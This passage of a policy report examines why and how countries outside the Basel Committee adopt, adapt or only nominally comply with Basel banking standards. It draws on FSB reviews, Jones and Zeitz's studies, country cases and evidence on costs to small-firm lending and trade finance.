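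The Financial Stability Board's *Thematic Review on FSB Global Regulatory Framework for Crypto-asset Activities* (2025) found that 11 of 28 jurisdictions had finalised a framework for crypto-asset markets and 5 of 29 had done so for stablecoins, counting the EU as one jurisdiction. It also found "significant gaps and inconsistencies" that could threaten financial stability. Many frameworks did not cover borrowing, lending or trading with borrowed money, which are among crypto firms' riskier activities.

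Among the jurisdictions reviewed, non-members did better than members on the first set of recommendations. Five of the ten non-members outside the EU (the Bahamas, Bermuda, Chile, Nigeria and Thailand) had finalised their frameworks, compared with six of 18 members. Non-members in general may not be ahead, because those in the review had volunteered, and a government with a new law to show has more reason to volunteer than one without. The FSB acknowledged that progress in countries outside the review was unknown.

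The "finalised" stage means that the rules are complete and public, but they may not yet be in effect and need not cover every recommendation. China and Saudi Arabia are in the group with no framework because they prohibit crypto-asset activities. The FSB accepts that a ban can reduce the risks if the authorities enforce it, but the table groups these two with any country that has done nothing.

An annex to the same report shows that governments get good results more easily when they rate themselves. The FSB sent a shorter survey to a larger group and received 71 responses. All the FSB members that answered reported at least some existing rules for crypto-assets, as did 72% of non-members. Yet the review team had put India and Mexico, both FSB members, in the group with no framework. The team excluded rules against money laundering because they don't deal with financial stability, but some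 governments probably counted them. The FSB warned that it had not assessed the survey answers rigorously.

About 63% of non-members in the survey had a timeline for meeting the recommendations on crypto-asset markets, and 51% had one for stablecoins. Only 49% expected to meet the crypto-asset market recommendations by the end of 2025. The FSB took the timelines as evidence that its recommendations were "widely recognised and adopted beyond its membership", but a timeline is only a plan to adopt them. The early Basel II surveys had also mixed plans with adoption.

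The most useful part of the review compares the rules with what supervisors had done. The Netherlands had licensed 14 crypto firms under the EU's finished framework and reported no examinations. France had licensed six and reported only checks on money laundering. Neither had had much time to examine firms, because the EU rules for them had applied only since December 2024. In the Philippines, the framework was not yet final, but the central bank was already examining firms both on site and remotely. The Netherlands therefore ranks ahead of the Philippines on its legal framework but behind it on inspections.

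Bermuda, another non-member, had both. Its framework dates from 2018, and the supervisor uses ratings of each firm's risk and importance to decide how closely to watch it. Even there, the Financial Stability Board doubted that inspections limited to three days on site were long enough. Across the whole group it found a "near absence of concrete supervisory actions". The review did not assess whether the rules worked, so it is better evidence of how often supervisors inspected firms than of how well they did it.

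### Evidence on enforcement

Neither of the surveys of bank rules, the FSI's 2015 questionnaire and the 2018 study, covered how many examiners a country had, how often they inspected banks or whether they had ever penalised one. The closest substitute is the grades countries receive against the Core Principles in the Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP). IMF and World Bank assessors visit the country, talk to supervisors and banks, and look at how officials use their powers.

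FSAP assessors grade each principle separately, so they judge a country's capital rules apart from its supervisor's resources and inspections. The invented country might get a reasonable grade for its capital rules and poor ones for resources and inspections. A foreign supervisor would learn far more from that pattern than from the country's place among the 60.

These grades are hard to turn into a count of non-members that apply the rules. The IMF and World Bank publish a detailed assessment only if the government agrees, so the countries with the worst results may be missing. Many small countries wait years between reviews. The Committee has also rewritten the principles several times, so a country assessed in 2010 and another assessed in 2025 were graded against different versions. A country's grade could therefore fall even if its supervision had not worsened. *The 2024 Revised Basel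 Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision* (Chatain, Salomao Garcia and Yetisen Teker, 2025), a World Bank report, covers the benefits and practical challenges of the latest version for developing economies. There appears to be no recent published tally of non-members' grades to fill the last row of the table.

Other evidence suggests that the gap between law and practice is wide in poorer countries. The Global Solutions Initiative brief, which draws on case studies of eleven low- and lower-middle-income countries, reports that supervisors there are short of staff and money and lose good staff to better-paying banks. The main difficulty is the complexity of the rules, because supervisors need people who understand each complicated rule as well as the banks do. The amount of capital is a smaller problem, since most of these countries already require more than Basel III does.

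If that is right, a rise in the survey totals could coincide with worse supervision. Suppose the invented country adopts the liquidity coverage ratio next year and moves two of its five examiners from inspecting loans to processing the new reports. Having two of the five Basel III requirements instead of one would count as progress in any survey, but fewer examiners would be left to discover that the bank's capital ratio is 6.9% and not 10%.

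A better survey would need only a few more questions, such as how many banks the supervisor inspected on site last year, how much those banks had to add to their loan-loss provisions as a result, and how many had to raise capital or stop paying dividends. The answers would be imperfect, since a supervisor with honest banks would have few corrections to report. Still, if no examiner in a country has required a correction in ten years that included at least one recession, the country has probably adopted the rules only on paper.

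## Why non-members adopt rules they did not write

Even when a government adopts a rule only on paper, officials have to draft it, get it approved and deal with complaints from banks. Governments outside the Basel Committee have been adopting its standards for more than thirty years, though they never promised to. By the late 1990s more than a hundred of them had based their national rules on Basel I, according to *Financial convergence in the financial periphery* (Jones and Zeitz, 2019). Basel II and Basel III also spread beyond the Committee's members, without anyone campaigning for it.

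Official advice often favored slower adoption. In 2011 the FSB, the IMF and the World Bank advised developing countries with simple financial systems or few supervisors to meet the Core Principles first and adopt the newer capital standards at their own pace. Jones (2020), in *The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries*, found that many moved faster than this advice seemed to warrant. Emily Jones, a political economist at Oxford, has led much of the systematic research on why. The evidence therefore comes largely from one group of researchers, although it includes both statistics and interviews.

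### When outsiders copy and when they need a push

In *The International Politics of Harmonization*, Beth Simmons (2001) asked when countries copy a dominant regulator on their own and when others have to press them. In Simmons's account, the largest financial centres, mainly the United States, change their rules first. What happens next depends on whether other countries gain by copying them, and on how much the dominant centre suffers if they don't.

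Countries benefit from copying stricter bank capital rules because banks from countries with lax rules look riskier to lenders and pay more to borrow. Their governments therefore have a reason to tighten the rules without outside pressure. The incentive is the opposite for money laundering. A country that does not check where deposits come from attracts more of them and would lose business by copying stricter rules, while the harm falls on other countries. Simmons expects pressure in such cases, and there has been a lot of it. In 2000 the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, began publishing a blacklist of uncooperative countries. Jones and Zeitz treat this as an exception, and found little evidence that governments directly press each other to adopt other financial standards.

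The spread of Basel I fits Simmons's argument well. But the argument is about markets in general and doesn't explain why Kenya had adopted parts of Basel II and III by 2015 when its neighbours Tanzania and Ethiopia had adopted none.

### Counting the parts and tracing the links

*The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards* (Jones and Zeitz, 2017) estimates how non-members' adoption of Basel II and Basel III varied with their characteristics. It divides Basel II into ten parts and Basel III into eight, and uses the Financial Stability Institute's surveys to count how many parts each non-member had adopted. The average non-member had adopted about two parts of Basel II by 2008.

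The best predictor of how much of Basel II a country had adopted was financial depth, meaning credit to the private sector relative to the size of the economy. A country with financial depth one standard deviation higher than another's (about 39% of GDP) had typically adopted two more parts. A country with at least one bank operating abroad had adopted 1.15 more parts than a country with none. Countries with better overall regulation, larger stock markets and a few dominant banks also adopted more. Neither the foreign-owned share of the banking system nor the amount of capital banks already held made a clear difference.

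Surprisingly, the number of supervisors per bank didn't matter either, but the data on supervisors are poor. China reported 16,546 banking supervisors and New Zealand seven, so the two were probably counting different things. The other results are rough too. Many countries lacked data, so Jones and Zeitz tested most characteristics one at a time, controlling only for financial depth. An apparent effect of large stock markets may therefore partly reflect something else that countries with large stock markets have in common.

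In their 2019 paper, Jones and Zeitz tested whether a country's choice depends on the choices of countries it has links with. If the banks of the invented country from the previous section have subsidiaries in two other countries, which have adopted eight and four parts of Basel II, the average is six. Jones and Zeitz calculated this average for every country and compared it with the number of parts the country itself had adopted. They did the same for four other kinds of link. Because they used averages, a country doesn't score higher just for having many links.

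| Countries linked by | Effect in 2008 | Effect in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| The country's own banks operating there | 0.57 | Not clear |
| Shared membership of a supervisors' network | 1.09 | Not clear |
| The same sovereign credit rating | Not clear | 0.28 |
| Foreign banks that have come from there | Not clear | Borderline |
| Heavy trade | Not clear | Not clear |

Each figure is the number of extra parts a country adopts when the countries it is linked to have adopted one more on average. If the two host countries in the example averaged seven parts instead of six, the invented country would be expected to have adopted about half a part more. Jones and Zeitz included trade to check whether adoption simply followed general economic ties. If it did, trading partners would matter too, but in these estimates they did not.

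The results for 2008 and 2013 differ partly because the samples cover different countries. The 2008 sample had 96 countries, including China, Brazil and South Korea. By 2013 the G20 countries had joined the Committee, and Jones and Zeitz had also left out the EU countries, so the remaining 65 were generally smaller and poorer.

### Access to foreign markets

A bank that wants to open in another country needs a licence from the host supervisor, and a careful host will ask whether the bank is well supervised at home. The collapse of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International in 1991 made hosts much more careful, because no single authority had supervised the whole group. The US Congress responded with a law under which the Federal Reserve generally licenses a foreign bank only if its home authority supervises the entire group. In 1992 the Basel Committee told host supervisors that they could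 restrict or refuse banks whose home supervision was inadequate.

A host with doubts can also insist that the bank open a subsidiary, a separate local company with its own capital, instead of a branch. Suppose the example bank, with 12 of capital, wants to lend 20 abroad. If it uses a branch, all 12 can cover losses on any of its loans. If the host requires a subsidiary with 2 of capital, that 2 must stay in the host country and can't cover losses at home. The bank also finds it harder to use deposits from one country to fund loans in the other.

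US law does not require a foreign bank's home country to adopt Basel II, but American and European officials treated compliance with the Core Principles, and from 2007 with Basel II, as the usual sign of sound supervision. Regulators who wanted to help their banks expand abroad therefore had a reason to adopt both. The political scientist Hyoung-kyu Chey found that Taiwan and South Korea adopted Basel I largely because their regulators feared that foreign markets would otherwise close to their banks. Most of the benefit goes to the banks that expand, though the same rules also apply to banks that operate only at home.

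The statistics support this channel for 2008, but access to New York or London can explain only a small part of the result, because only about 10% of non-members' foreign banking links in 2007 led to a Basel Committee country. Most of these banks were expanding into other non-member countries. For their supervisors, the benefit of a shared standard was probably that officials who use the same definitions and reports can deal with each other more easily. Nigerian banks, for instance, pressed for better regulation in the West African countries where they had opened.

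The paper also records only where banks already operated, so it would miss a government that adopted Basel II to get its first bank into Europe. However, the effect of banks abroad disappeared in 2013 and when Jones and Zeitz tried a different type of model. Adopting Basel standards has also lost value as a signal, because the United States and the EU have come to distrust each other's versions of Basel III since the financial crisis.

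At first, countries seemed to adopt more of Basel II when their foreign banks came from places that had made progress with it. In 2008 Colombia and Madagascar each had six foreign-owned banks. Colombia's came from rich countries that had made good progress with Basel II, and Colombia had adopted six of its ten parts. Madagascar's came from France, Mauritius and Mali, and Madagascar had adopted one. Vietnamese regulators also wanted Basel II to share a "common language" with the home supervisors of incoming banks.

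But this effect largely disappeared once Jones and Zeitz accounted for the other links. Jones had expected foreign banks to campaign for Basel rules because the rules would burden their smaller local competitors, but found no case of this in eleven countries and regions. Foreign banks adapted to the local market and wanted much the same rules as local banks. Some advised regulators against the more complex parts of Basel III.

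### The IMF and the World Bank

The IMF and the World Bank can press a country to adopt standards through their reviews and loans. The political scientist Andrew Walter recounts in *The political economy of post crisis regulatory response* that the G7 governments used the two institutions to promote financial standards after the Asian crises of the late 1990s. The main tool was the FSAP, which graded countries against the Core Principles. Walter adds that the standards were voluntary, which sharply limited what the two institutions could enforce.

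Pressure to adopt the rules comes in stages. Assessors list weaknesses and recommend changes. The IMF can offer experts to help make those changes, and can raise the recommendations again when the country needs a loan. If the government lets the IMF publish the assessment, investors can read it too. A government that makes the changes gets money, training and some credibility. It also gives up control, since the Core Principles call for supervisors who are independent of ministers and can act against well-connected banks.

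This is pressure to meet the Core Principles, not to adopt Basel II or III. Under the 2012 version of the principles, a country could comply without following any of the Basel capital accords. Assessors would assess a country against an accord only if it had declared that it had voluntarily adopted it. A government that declared it had adopted Basel III without intending to follow it could therefore get a worse grade than one that had made no declaration.

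The IMF has given conflicting advice on adopting the Basel capital standards. It told Belize that the country could do without Basel II, but it pushed strongly for Basel II and III in the West African Economic and Monetary Union, eight mostly French-speaking countries with a shared central bank. Both followed its advice, and the union adopted ten of the standards' eighteen parts.

Jones and Zeitz took account of whether a country had had an IMF agreement in the previous three years, but do not list this among the factors that predicted adoption. The IMF could still have influence, because the average effect of its programmes would be close to zero if it encouraged some borrowers to adopt and discouraged others, and both groups followed its advice. The West African and Belizean cases suggest that something like this happened. Earlier research by the political scientist Meredith Wilf found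 that dealings with the IMF helped to explain who adopted Basel I, which the IMF recommended much more consistently. Even then, borrowers often delayed or avoided the changes they had agreed to make.

### Investors and rating agencies

A foreign investor considering a Ghanaian bank's bonds can't inspect the bank's loans. Knowing that the bank reports under Basel II is an easy substitute, and some institutions that advise investors use it as one. The rating agency Fitch, for example, said that Colombian banks trailed their international peers because Colombia had not fully aligned its rules with Basel III. A leading Ghanaian banker argued in 2018 that Nigeria and other African markets were moving closer to international norms, and that Ghana must not be "left behind" in attracting capital.

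To test this, Jones and Zeitz treated countries with the same sovereign credit rating as competitors for the same investors. In 2008, for instance, Namibia had the same rating as Brazil, Croatia, India and Peru. The effect of competitors' adoption was unclear that year, but in 2013 it was the only effect that remained clear when tested together with the others. The estimate was only 0.28, but competitors' adoption varies far more between countries than network partners' adoption does. A typical difference in competitors' adoption was therefore associated with a difference of almost 0.9 parts in a country's own adoption, about the same as for networks in 2008.

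A shared rating is an imperfect sign of competition, because countries with the same rating also tend to have similar incomes and political risks and might adopt similar rules independently. Controlling for financial depth and region removes only some of this similarity. Neither study measured whether adoption made borrowing cheaper, so the evidence shows only that governments believe it does.

This belief may be enough to shift behaviour, according to the Global Solutions Initiative brief on developing countries, which draws on the same Oxford research. The brief found that worries about reputation and competition lead regulators to adopt standards that do not suit their banks. Any reward goes mainly to governments and large banks that borrow abroad.

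### Regulators' networks and training

Supervisors from different countries meet regularly in groups such as the Caribbean Group of Banking Supervisors, the Islamic Financial Services Board and the Basel Consultative Group. Jones and Zeitz counted twelve such networks. Their members discuss how to introduce Basel rules, often with officials from the Basel Committee, and some take courses at the Financial Stability Institute. Officials may learn at these meetings that a rule works. But evidence from other countries is often thin, and they may simply want to do what respected colleagues do.

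Regulators also have a selfish reason to adopt international standards. A regulator that designs its own rule gets the blame if a bank fails under it, but one that adopted the international standard can say that everyone was using it. Adopting the standard also improves the regulator's professional standing, while the banks pay most of the cost of compliance.

Networks had the largest effect in 2008, but the estimate of 1.09 is too large to take at face value. It would mean that countries respond to their peers more than one for one. If every country in a network did that, each round of copying would be bigger than the last, until every country had adopted every rule. The estimate probably also includes the effects of things network members share, such as similar banks or a regional agreement to align their rules. Jones and Zeitz allowed for differences between regions, which reduces this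 problem, and the effect remained in their alternative models. It was no longer clear in the main estimates for 2013.

Interviews in individual countries make the channel more believable. In Kenya, the push came from a very independent central bank with close ties to international policy circles. Tanzania had promised for years to follow Basel standards but gave them priority only from 2009, after a new central bank governor with similar ties took over. Bolivia is the most striking example because its left-wing government wanted to direct lending itself. Its bank regulator, an active member of international networks, still wrote a wide range of Basel rules into a 2013 law. Politicians then added their own controls on lending to the same law.

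### Politicians who want a financial centre

Some politicians champion the standards because they hope to turn their capital city into a regional financial centre, as Singapore and Mauritius did, or at least to attract foreign money into local banks. Rwanda kept to Basel I for years, but in 2015 its government committed to adopting Basel II and III quickly, partly to make Kigali a financial hub. The rules were meant for the banking system Rwanda hoped to have, as its financial sector was still small.

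Politicians who steer bank loans to chosen industries or friends have the opposite incentive, because they lose that power if a supervisor starts to check whether the loans are sound. Offshore centres that depend on secrecy may also refuse a standard in order to reassure their customers. Jones and Zeitz found some statistical support for the role of politics. Countries that already relied on private investors and auditors to monitor banks adopted more of both Basel II and Basel III. But that measures a country's general approach, and case studies are much better at showing what politicians intend.

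### Eleven countries

Jones's book has the largest set of case studies. Fourteen researchers traced how ten countries and the West African union responded to Basel standards from the late 1990s. They interviewed more than 200 regulators, bankers and other experts, and promised them anonymity because the subject was politically sensitive. Of these cases, only Pakistan, Kenya and Nigeria had adopted any part of Basel II or III in 2015, but all except Ethiopia had done so by January 2019.

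| Outcome | Who or what drove it | Cases, with parts adopted out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious adoption | Politicians | Pakistan 14, Rwanda 10, Ghana 8 |
| Ambitious adoption | The IMF | West African union 10 |
| Selective adoption | Regulators | Tanzania 8, Kenya 7, Bolivia 5 |
| Mock compliance | Regulators | Nigeria 6 |
| Mock compliance | Politicians | Angola 5, Vietnam 3 |
| No adoption | Politicians | Ethiopia 0 |

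A country counts as an ambitious adopter if it has adopted at least one of the harder parts, such as Basel III's liquidity rules or letting banks use their own risk models. Selective adopters have adopted only the simpler methods and the basic capital requirements. This is why Ghana and Tanzania are classified differently even though they have adopted the same number of parts. Nigeria has adopted more parts than Bolivia, but it is classified as mock compliance because its supervisors were slow to enforce them.

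In Pakistan, the reasons for adopting Basel standards changed over time. Natalya Naqvi, who wrote the chapter, found that the World Bank and the IMF drove the adoption of Basel I in the 1980s. In the 1990s and early 2000s, politicians who wanted to expand financial services pushed for Basel II, and regulators later took over from them. Pakistani banks that had expanded abroad then asked for Basel III. By that time politicians, regulators and large banks all wanted the standards, which was rare among the eleven cases, and Pakistan went further in adopting them than any other case.

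Angola adopted the rules under pressure and mostly did not apply them. Its banks often lent to political insiders without collateral, and the regime used credit and bank licences to keep its supporters loyal. After a balance-of-payments crisis in 2009 and the fall in oil prices from 2014, Angolan banks risked losing their links to the global financial system. The government quickly issued many new regulations, but the insiders still had their loans, and officials either did not implement or did not enforce the rules. The chapter, by Rebecca Engebretsen and Ricardo Soares de Oliveira, takes its title from "For the English to see", a Portuguese expression for things done for show.

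Ethiopia openly declined to adopt the standards. Its officials knew them well from the IMF and donors, but the government wanted to steer credit towards industry, as South Korea and Taiwan had done. Its banking system was the least internationalised of the eleven, so no Ethiopian bank needed a licence in London. Toni Weis, who studied the country for the book, concluded that Ethiopia's bank supervisors had little use for Basel II or III. Weis also saw growing pressure for more openness, as domestic banks struggled to finance further growth.

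### Mock compliance

Walter named the practice "mock compliance" in *Governing Finance* (2008), a study of how Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand took up international standards after the Asian crisis. Walter argues that it is most likely when outsiders press hard for a standard, real compliance would hurt powerful people at home, and outsiders can't easily check whether a government has complied. In Malaysia and Thailand, for example, families that owned banks resisted disclosure rules that would have revealed how much the banks were lending to the families' other companies. Governments complied better with standards that anyone could check, such as a timetable for publishing economic statistics.

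Bank capital is easy to fake by this test. A foreign investor can read the law online but can't tell whether an examiner made the example bank write off its bad loans. Angola meets all three of Walter's conditions. The risk also extends to rich countries and members. Chey used the similar term "cosmetic compliance" for the conduct of Japan, a founding member of the Basel Committee, from 1998 to 2003.

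Weak enforcement is sometimes unintentional, because supervisors try to enforce the rules but lack the staff. In Nigeria, the regulators themselves wanted Basel II, but they feared that strict enforcement would force them to step in at several fragile banks, which could reduce confidence in the rest. Outsiders may see the same unenforced rule in each case, but more examiners would help only where staff are short, and would have done little in Angola.

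### What separates the explanations

The channels usually work together, so it is hard to tell how much each one matters. A country with banks abroad also tends to have an internationally minded regulator, a credit rating to protect and a minister who talks to the IMF. Cases in which some channels were missing are the most useful for separating their effects.

Ghana comes closest to a natural experiment. It moved towards Basel standards under the New Patriotic Party, because the party wanted Ghana to be West Africa's financial centre. It stopped under the National Democratic Congress, which gave priority to local banks and industry. Ghana's neighbours and its membership of supervisors' networks stayed the same when the government changed, and the IMF programme agreed in 2015 continued under both parties. This is good evidence that politicians can decide whether a country adopts the standards.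 However, several Ghanaian banks were also in serious trouble in 2017, when the new government started its reform, and that would have given any government a reason to act.

In the West African union, by contrast, banks had few international connections, and neither the national governments nor the domestic banks did much to promote the reform. The shared central bank adopted the standards anyway, so market pressure was not necessary for adoption. But the central bank had close ties to both the IMF and regulators' networks, so their influences can't be separated in this case.

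Ethiopia shows that contact with the IMF and donors is not enough by itself to make a country adopt Basel standards. Because Ethiopia lacked both international banking and political will, its case can't show which of the two was needed. It may soon provide a better test. The IMF approved a large new loan for Ethiopia in July 2024, and that December the Ethiopian parliament voted to let in foreign banks. If Ethiopia now adopts Basel II while the state still directs much of the credit, outside pressure will look more important than it did in 2019, and the next question will be whether anyone enforces the rules.

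The cases suggest that pressure from lenders, investors and foreign supervisors can make a government feel that it must adopt a rule, but whether its officials then apply the rule depends mostly on who at home would gain or lose from it. The statistical studies count only adoption, so Angola's five parts count the same as Bolivia's five, and the studies probably overstate the influence of outside links.

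### Whether consultation raised adoption

Jones identifies four incentives to adopt the standards: politicians' search for foreign capital, banks' expansion abroad, regulators' contact with their peers, and dealings with the IMF and the World Bank. None of these depends on a country having had a say in the standards. Jones also judges that the existing consultation arrangements "fall far short" of giving poorer countries a voice. The timing suggests that adoption didn't require consultation, since Basel I had spread to more than a hundred non-members before the FSB or any of its regional groups existed.

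The network effect in the 2019 paper doesn't show that consultation leads countries to adopt rules, although the Basel Consultative Group is one of the twelve networks. The paper measures how much a country's fellow members had adopted, and doesn't estimate what difference a seat in the group made. It gives a link through the Caribbean group the same weight as a link through the Basel group. Members also seem to have mostly shared experience of applying existing rules, which is closer to training than to consultation.

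A direct test would record when each non-member joined the consultative group and compare its adoption before and after with that of similar countries that joined later or never. It would have to control for each country's banks abroad, credit rating, and IMF programmes. The Global Economic Governance Programme, the Oxford research centre that Jones directs, has published its dataset of more than 100 jurisdictions, which other researchers could build on. The comparison could still mislead, because regulators who already plan to adopt a standard are probably keener to join a group that discusses it.

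Another useful comparison would be between two standards in the same country, one that non-members helped draft and one that they did not, because lenders and investors would be the same for both. Outsiders would need to check both standards equally closely, and there is no obvious pair that meets this condition. The Core Principles and a capital standard do not, because the IMF grades countries only on the first.

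If consultation has an effect, it is more likely to show in enforcement than in the number of rules adopted. A regulator that helped simplify a rule may have a version its staff can apply. Tanzania, which took a selective approach and set different requirements for its development banks, might have had less work to do if the Basel text had already provided for such banks. Consultation would have made much less difference in Angola, where the obstacle was loans to insiders, or in Ethiopia, where the government objected to the whole approach.

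## Fitting the rules to smaller and poorer banking systems

Tanzania's separate requirements for its development banks are an example of proportionality, or applying simpler or lighter rules to smaller or less complex banks and banking systems. Nearly all the countries in the 2018 survey tailored the Basel rules in some way, which is hard to avoid in countries with few internationally active banks.

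### Three decisions

Raihan Zamil, an adviser at the Financial Stability Institute, divides the task of adapting the rules into three decisions: which banks to treat differently, which standards to change for them, and how to change each one.

Regulators usually make the first two changes together. Some sort their banks into classes and give each class its own rulebook. Others set a separate threshold for each standard, so a bank may be exempt from the market risk rule but not from the limit on large loans. Countries still on Basel I or II mostly make a single change that applies to every bank, because those rules are short enough that dividing the banks into classes would help little.

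The World Bank and Basel Committee's *Proportionality in bank regulation and supervision* (2021) reports a survey of 90 jurisdictions, including some Committee members. More than 80% tailored at least some rules, and about half of these divided their banks into tiers. Nearly all the jurisdictions with tiers considered a bank's importance to the financial system and its complexity or risk, and 71% also relied on supervisors' judgement. No low-income country in the survey used tiers.

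The third decision is how to change a standard. A regulator can leave out a part. Many Basel III countries drop the market risk charge for banks whose trading assets are below 5% of total assets, and often also below a fixed amount of money. The example bank from the opening section, with 200 of assets, could then hold just under 10 in trading assets without having to calculate the charge. A regulator can also choose the simplest method in the Basel text, such as fixed risk weights instead of banks' own models. Or it can write a domestic rule, as some countries do by requiring banks to hold liquid assets equal to a fixed share of their short-term debts, which avoids estimating withdrawals in a crisis.

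Many regulators combine a simpler calculation with a higher minimum ratio, which can make the rule stricter. Suppose the market risk charge would add 5 to the example bank's 120 of weighted assets. At an 8% minimum, the bank would need 10 of capital. If the regulator drops the charge but raises the minimum to 10%, the bank needs 12, which is all the capital it has.

But that depends on the bank. If its trading added 50 to weighted assets, it would need 13.6 in capital under the full rule and only 12 under the simple one. A flat ratio sets the same requirement for a cautious bank and a heavy trader, so a regulator who uses one also needs a limit on trading.

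### What the Committee allows

The Basel Committee's *Joint BCBS-BCG statement on proportionality* (2019), issued with its consultative group of non-member supervisors, is the closest thing to an official position on adapting the Basel standards. Even members' internationally active banks need not use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Non-members may adopt rules "broadly consistent with the principles" of the standards. Adapted rules should not make banks less resilient, and they should reflect the number of supervisors a country has and their capabilities.

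The statement gives no method for checking whether a simplified rule has made banks less resilient. A regulator could follow the previous example and calculate, for a sample of its banks, how much capital each needs under the full rule and under the simple one. Any bank that needs less under the simple rule deserves a closer look.

The World Council of Credit Unions, which represents member-owned savings and loan institutions, complained in *Basel Committee Reinforces the Need for Proportionality* that national regulators often apply the highest standard even where it is excessive for a credit union.

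In the 2021 survey, most respondents wanted global principles and case studies to help them adapt the standards. The Basel Committee (2022) then published considerations on proportionality, which the consultative group had written, so non-members helped draft this advice. But the considerations are voluntary and do not change any existing standard.

### One set of bonds, two weights

A regulator can tailor the rules for local banks, but not those that apply to their foreign owners. Local rules give the example bank's 60 of government bonds a risk weight of 0%, so its 12 of capital is 10% of its risk-weighted assets.

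Now suppose a bank from a rich country buys it. The parent has to calculate capital for the whole group under its own supervisor's rules. The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, the chapter of the Basel text that sets fixed risk weights, ties the weight on government bonds to the government's credit rating. Changing only that weight gives these results:

| Government's rating | Weight on its bonds | Weighted assets | Ratio |
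|---|---|---|---|
| AA– or better | 0% | 120 | 10.0% |
| A+ to A– | 20% | 132 | 9.1% |
| BBB+ to BBB– | 50% | 150 | 8.0% |
| BB+ to B–, or no rating | 100% | 180 | 6.7% |
| Below B– | 150% | 210 | 5.7% |

Many developing countries are in the fourth row, where the group needs 14.4 of capital, instead of 9.6, to support the subsidiary at 8%. If the group won't put in more than 12, the subsidiary could sell half its government bonds and use the money to repay depositors, which would reduce its weighted assets to 150.

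The Basel text does not require this outcome. A supervisor may set a lower weight for its own government's bonds if they are in local currency and the bank funds them in that currency. Supervisors of foreign parents "may also permit" their banks to use the lower weight. The 6.7% ratio therefore applies only if the parent's supervisor or risk managers insist on the higher weight.

The FSB's *Identifying the Effects of Regulatory Reforms on Emerging Market and Developing Economies* (2012), prepared with the IMF and the World Bank, drew on answers from 35 authorities, some of them FSB members. It reported that parent banks typically used global credit ratings when they added up the group's risks, even for local-currency bonds with local funding. Companies also rarely get a higher global rating than their government, so a sound local company could look risky too. Yet the EU allowed a risk weight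 of 0% for the bonds of all its member states, if the bank funded them in the same currency. Some developing countries saw such differences as a bias towards home markets.

At the higher weight of 100%, the foreign-owned bank must hold 4.8 of capital against its 60 of bonds. If capital costs the group 10 percentage points a year more than deposits, holding the bonds costs an extra 0.48 a year, or 0.8% of their value. A locally owned bank doesn't bear this cost, so foreign-owned banks would want a higher interest rate from the government or would buy fewer bonds.

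The parent's supervisor has a good argument too. If the government defaulted and the bonds lost 20% of their value, the bank would lose 12, all of its capital. The local weight of 0% requires no capital against that loss. A low weight helps a poor government borrow, but it also leaves the banks more exposed to the government's finances.

### Lending to small firms

Most of the concerns in the 2012 study were predictions, because many countries had barely begun to apply the reforms. The FSB (2013) reports that G20 leaders, meeting at Los Cabos that June, encouraged further monitoring of the effects on developing economies while remaining committed to the reforms. Researchers have since measured some of the effects, mainly on loans to small and medium-sized firms.

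The FSB's *Evaluation of the effects of financial regulatory reforms* (2019) found no material and persistent harm to small firms' financing in general. It compared the banks that the reforms affected most, usually the quarter with the least capital beforehand, with the rest. Data on 94 large banks in 18 jurisdictions from 2011 to 2018 showed no difference between the two groups in lending to small firms. Country-level figures from 22 FSB jurisdictions showed at most a weak effect. The results of eleven more detailed studies within countries were less uniform. Lending slowed temporarily in four jurisdictions, and the effect persisted in two.

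Fišera, Horváth and Melecký (2019), in *Basel III Implementation and SME Financing*, a World Bank working paper, found that Basel III had a moderately negative effect on firms' access to finance in developing economies. They compared 12 countries that had begun to adopt Basel III, eight of them without a seat on the Committee, with 20 that had not. Using surveys from before and after adoption, they measured how firms' ratings of their access to finance changed in each group. They adjusted for differences between firms, banks and countries, and for the fact that governments choose whether to adopt.

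Adoption made access worse by about a third of a standard deviation. On the five-point scale, that is roughly the drop from Peru's 3.8 to Ukraine's 3.4. In the sample that followed the same firms over time, firms with a bank account but no loan reported worse access, while firms that already had loans reported no clear change. The larger sample, which included different firms each time, did not show this difference.

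The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Suppose Basel III makes every bank in a country cut the growth of its small-firm lending from 6% to 4%. The FSB's method compares weak banks with strong ones, so it would find no effect. A comparison with countries that had not adopted Basel III would find the fall. But that comparison is reliable only if the two groups of countries are otherwise similar, and richer adopters such as Malaysia differ from Mali or Tajikistan in many ways. The surveys also recorded how firms felt about finance, not how much they borrowed. At most, this evidence supports modest harm to firms' financing in the first few years.

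Rojas-Suarez (2025), in *Aligning International Banking Regulation with the SDGs*, suggests a reason for such a cost. The Basel weight for a loan to a small firm is usually 85%, because few small firms have ratings, while a large company rated AA– gets 20%. At a minimum ratio of 8%, a bank needs 6.8 of capital for a loan of 100 to the small firm and 1.6 for the same loan to the large one. Many developing countries set a higher minimum. At 12%, the bank needs 10.2 and 2.4, so the gap grows from 5.2 to 7.8. Setting a higher but simpler ratio is the most common way to make up for a missing rule, and it may therefore push banks away from small firms. The Philippines dealt with this by adjusting the weight on such loans.

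### Trade finance and government bond markets

Exporters often rely on letters of credit, in which the buyer's bank promises to pay once the goods have been shipped. Developing countries feared that capital charges on these promises would make trade more expensive, although the promises are short-term and losses on them are low. Turkey's adoption of Basel II in July 2012 provided a test because it raised the risk weights on some foreign banks and lowered them on others.

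Demir, Michalski and Ors (2017), in *Risk-Based Capital Requirements for Banks and International Trade*, followed 16,662 Turkish exporters selling to 158 countries. Exporters used letters of credit for a smaller share of their sales where the risk weight on those letters rose, and for a larger share where it fell. Export growth did not change. Turkish firms seem to have found other ways of getting paid, though exporters in a poorer country with fewer banks might find that harder.

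The Committee had already eased its treatment of trade finance in October 2011, after G20 leaders asked for a review. Under the current text, a foreign-currency loan to an unrated bank normally can't have a lower risk weight than a loan to the government of the bank's home country, but short-term trade items are exempt. For a sound bank in a country rated B, the exemption can cut the weight from 100% to 20%, and the capital required for an exposure of 100 from 8 to 1.6.

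The effect on government bond markets is harder to judge. Banks in many developing countries rely mainly on government bonds to meet the liquidity coverage ratio. If a country had 800 of government bonds and ten banks identical to the example bank, those banks would together hold 600. If each needed 75 to meet the ratio, they would have to hold 750, leaving only 50 for everyone else to trade. Prices could then swing sharply whenever anyone bought or sold.

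Several authorities raised this risk in 2012, but they had no impact studies to support it. By then the Committee had offered countries with too few bonds some alternatives, such as letting banks pay the central bank for a guaranteed line of credit. Saudi Arabia had set up such a facility and South Africa had announced one.

### The cost in supervisors' time

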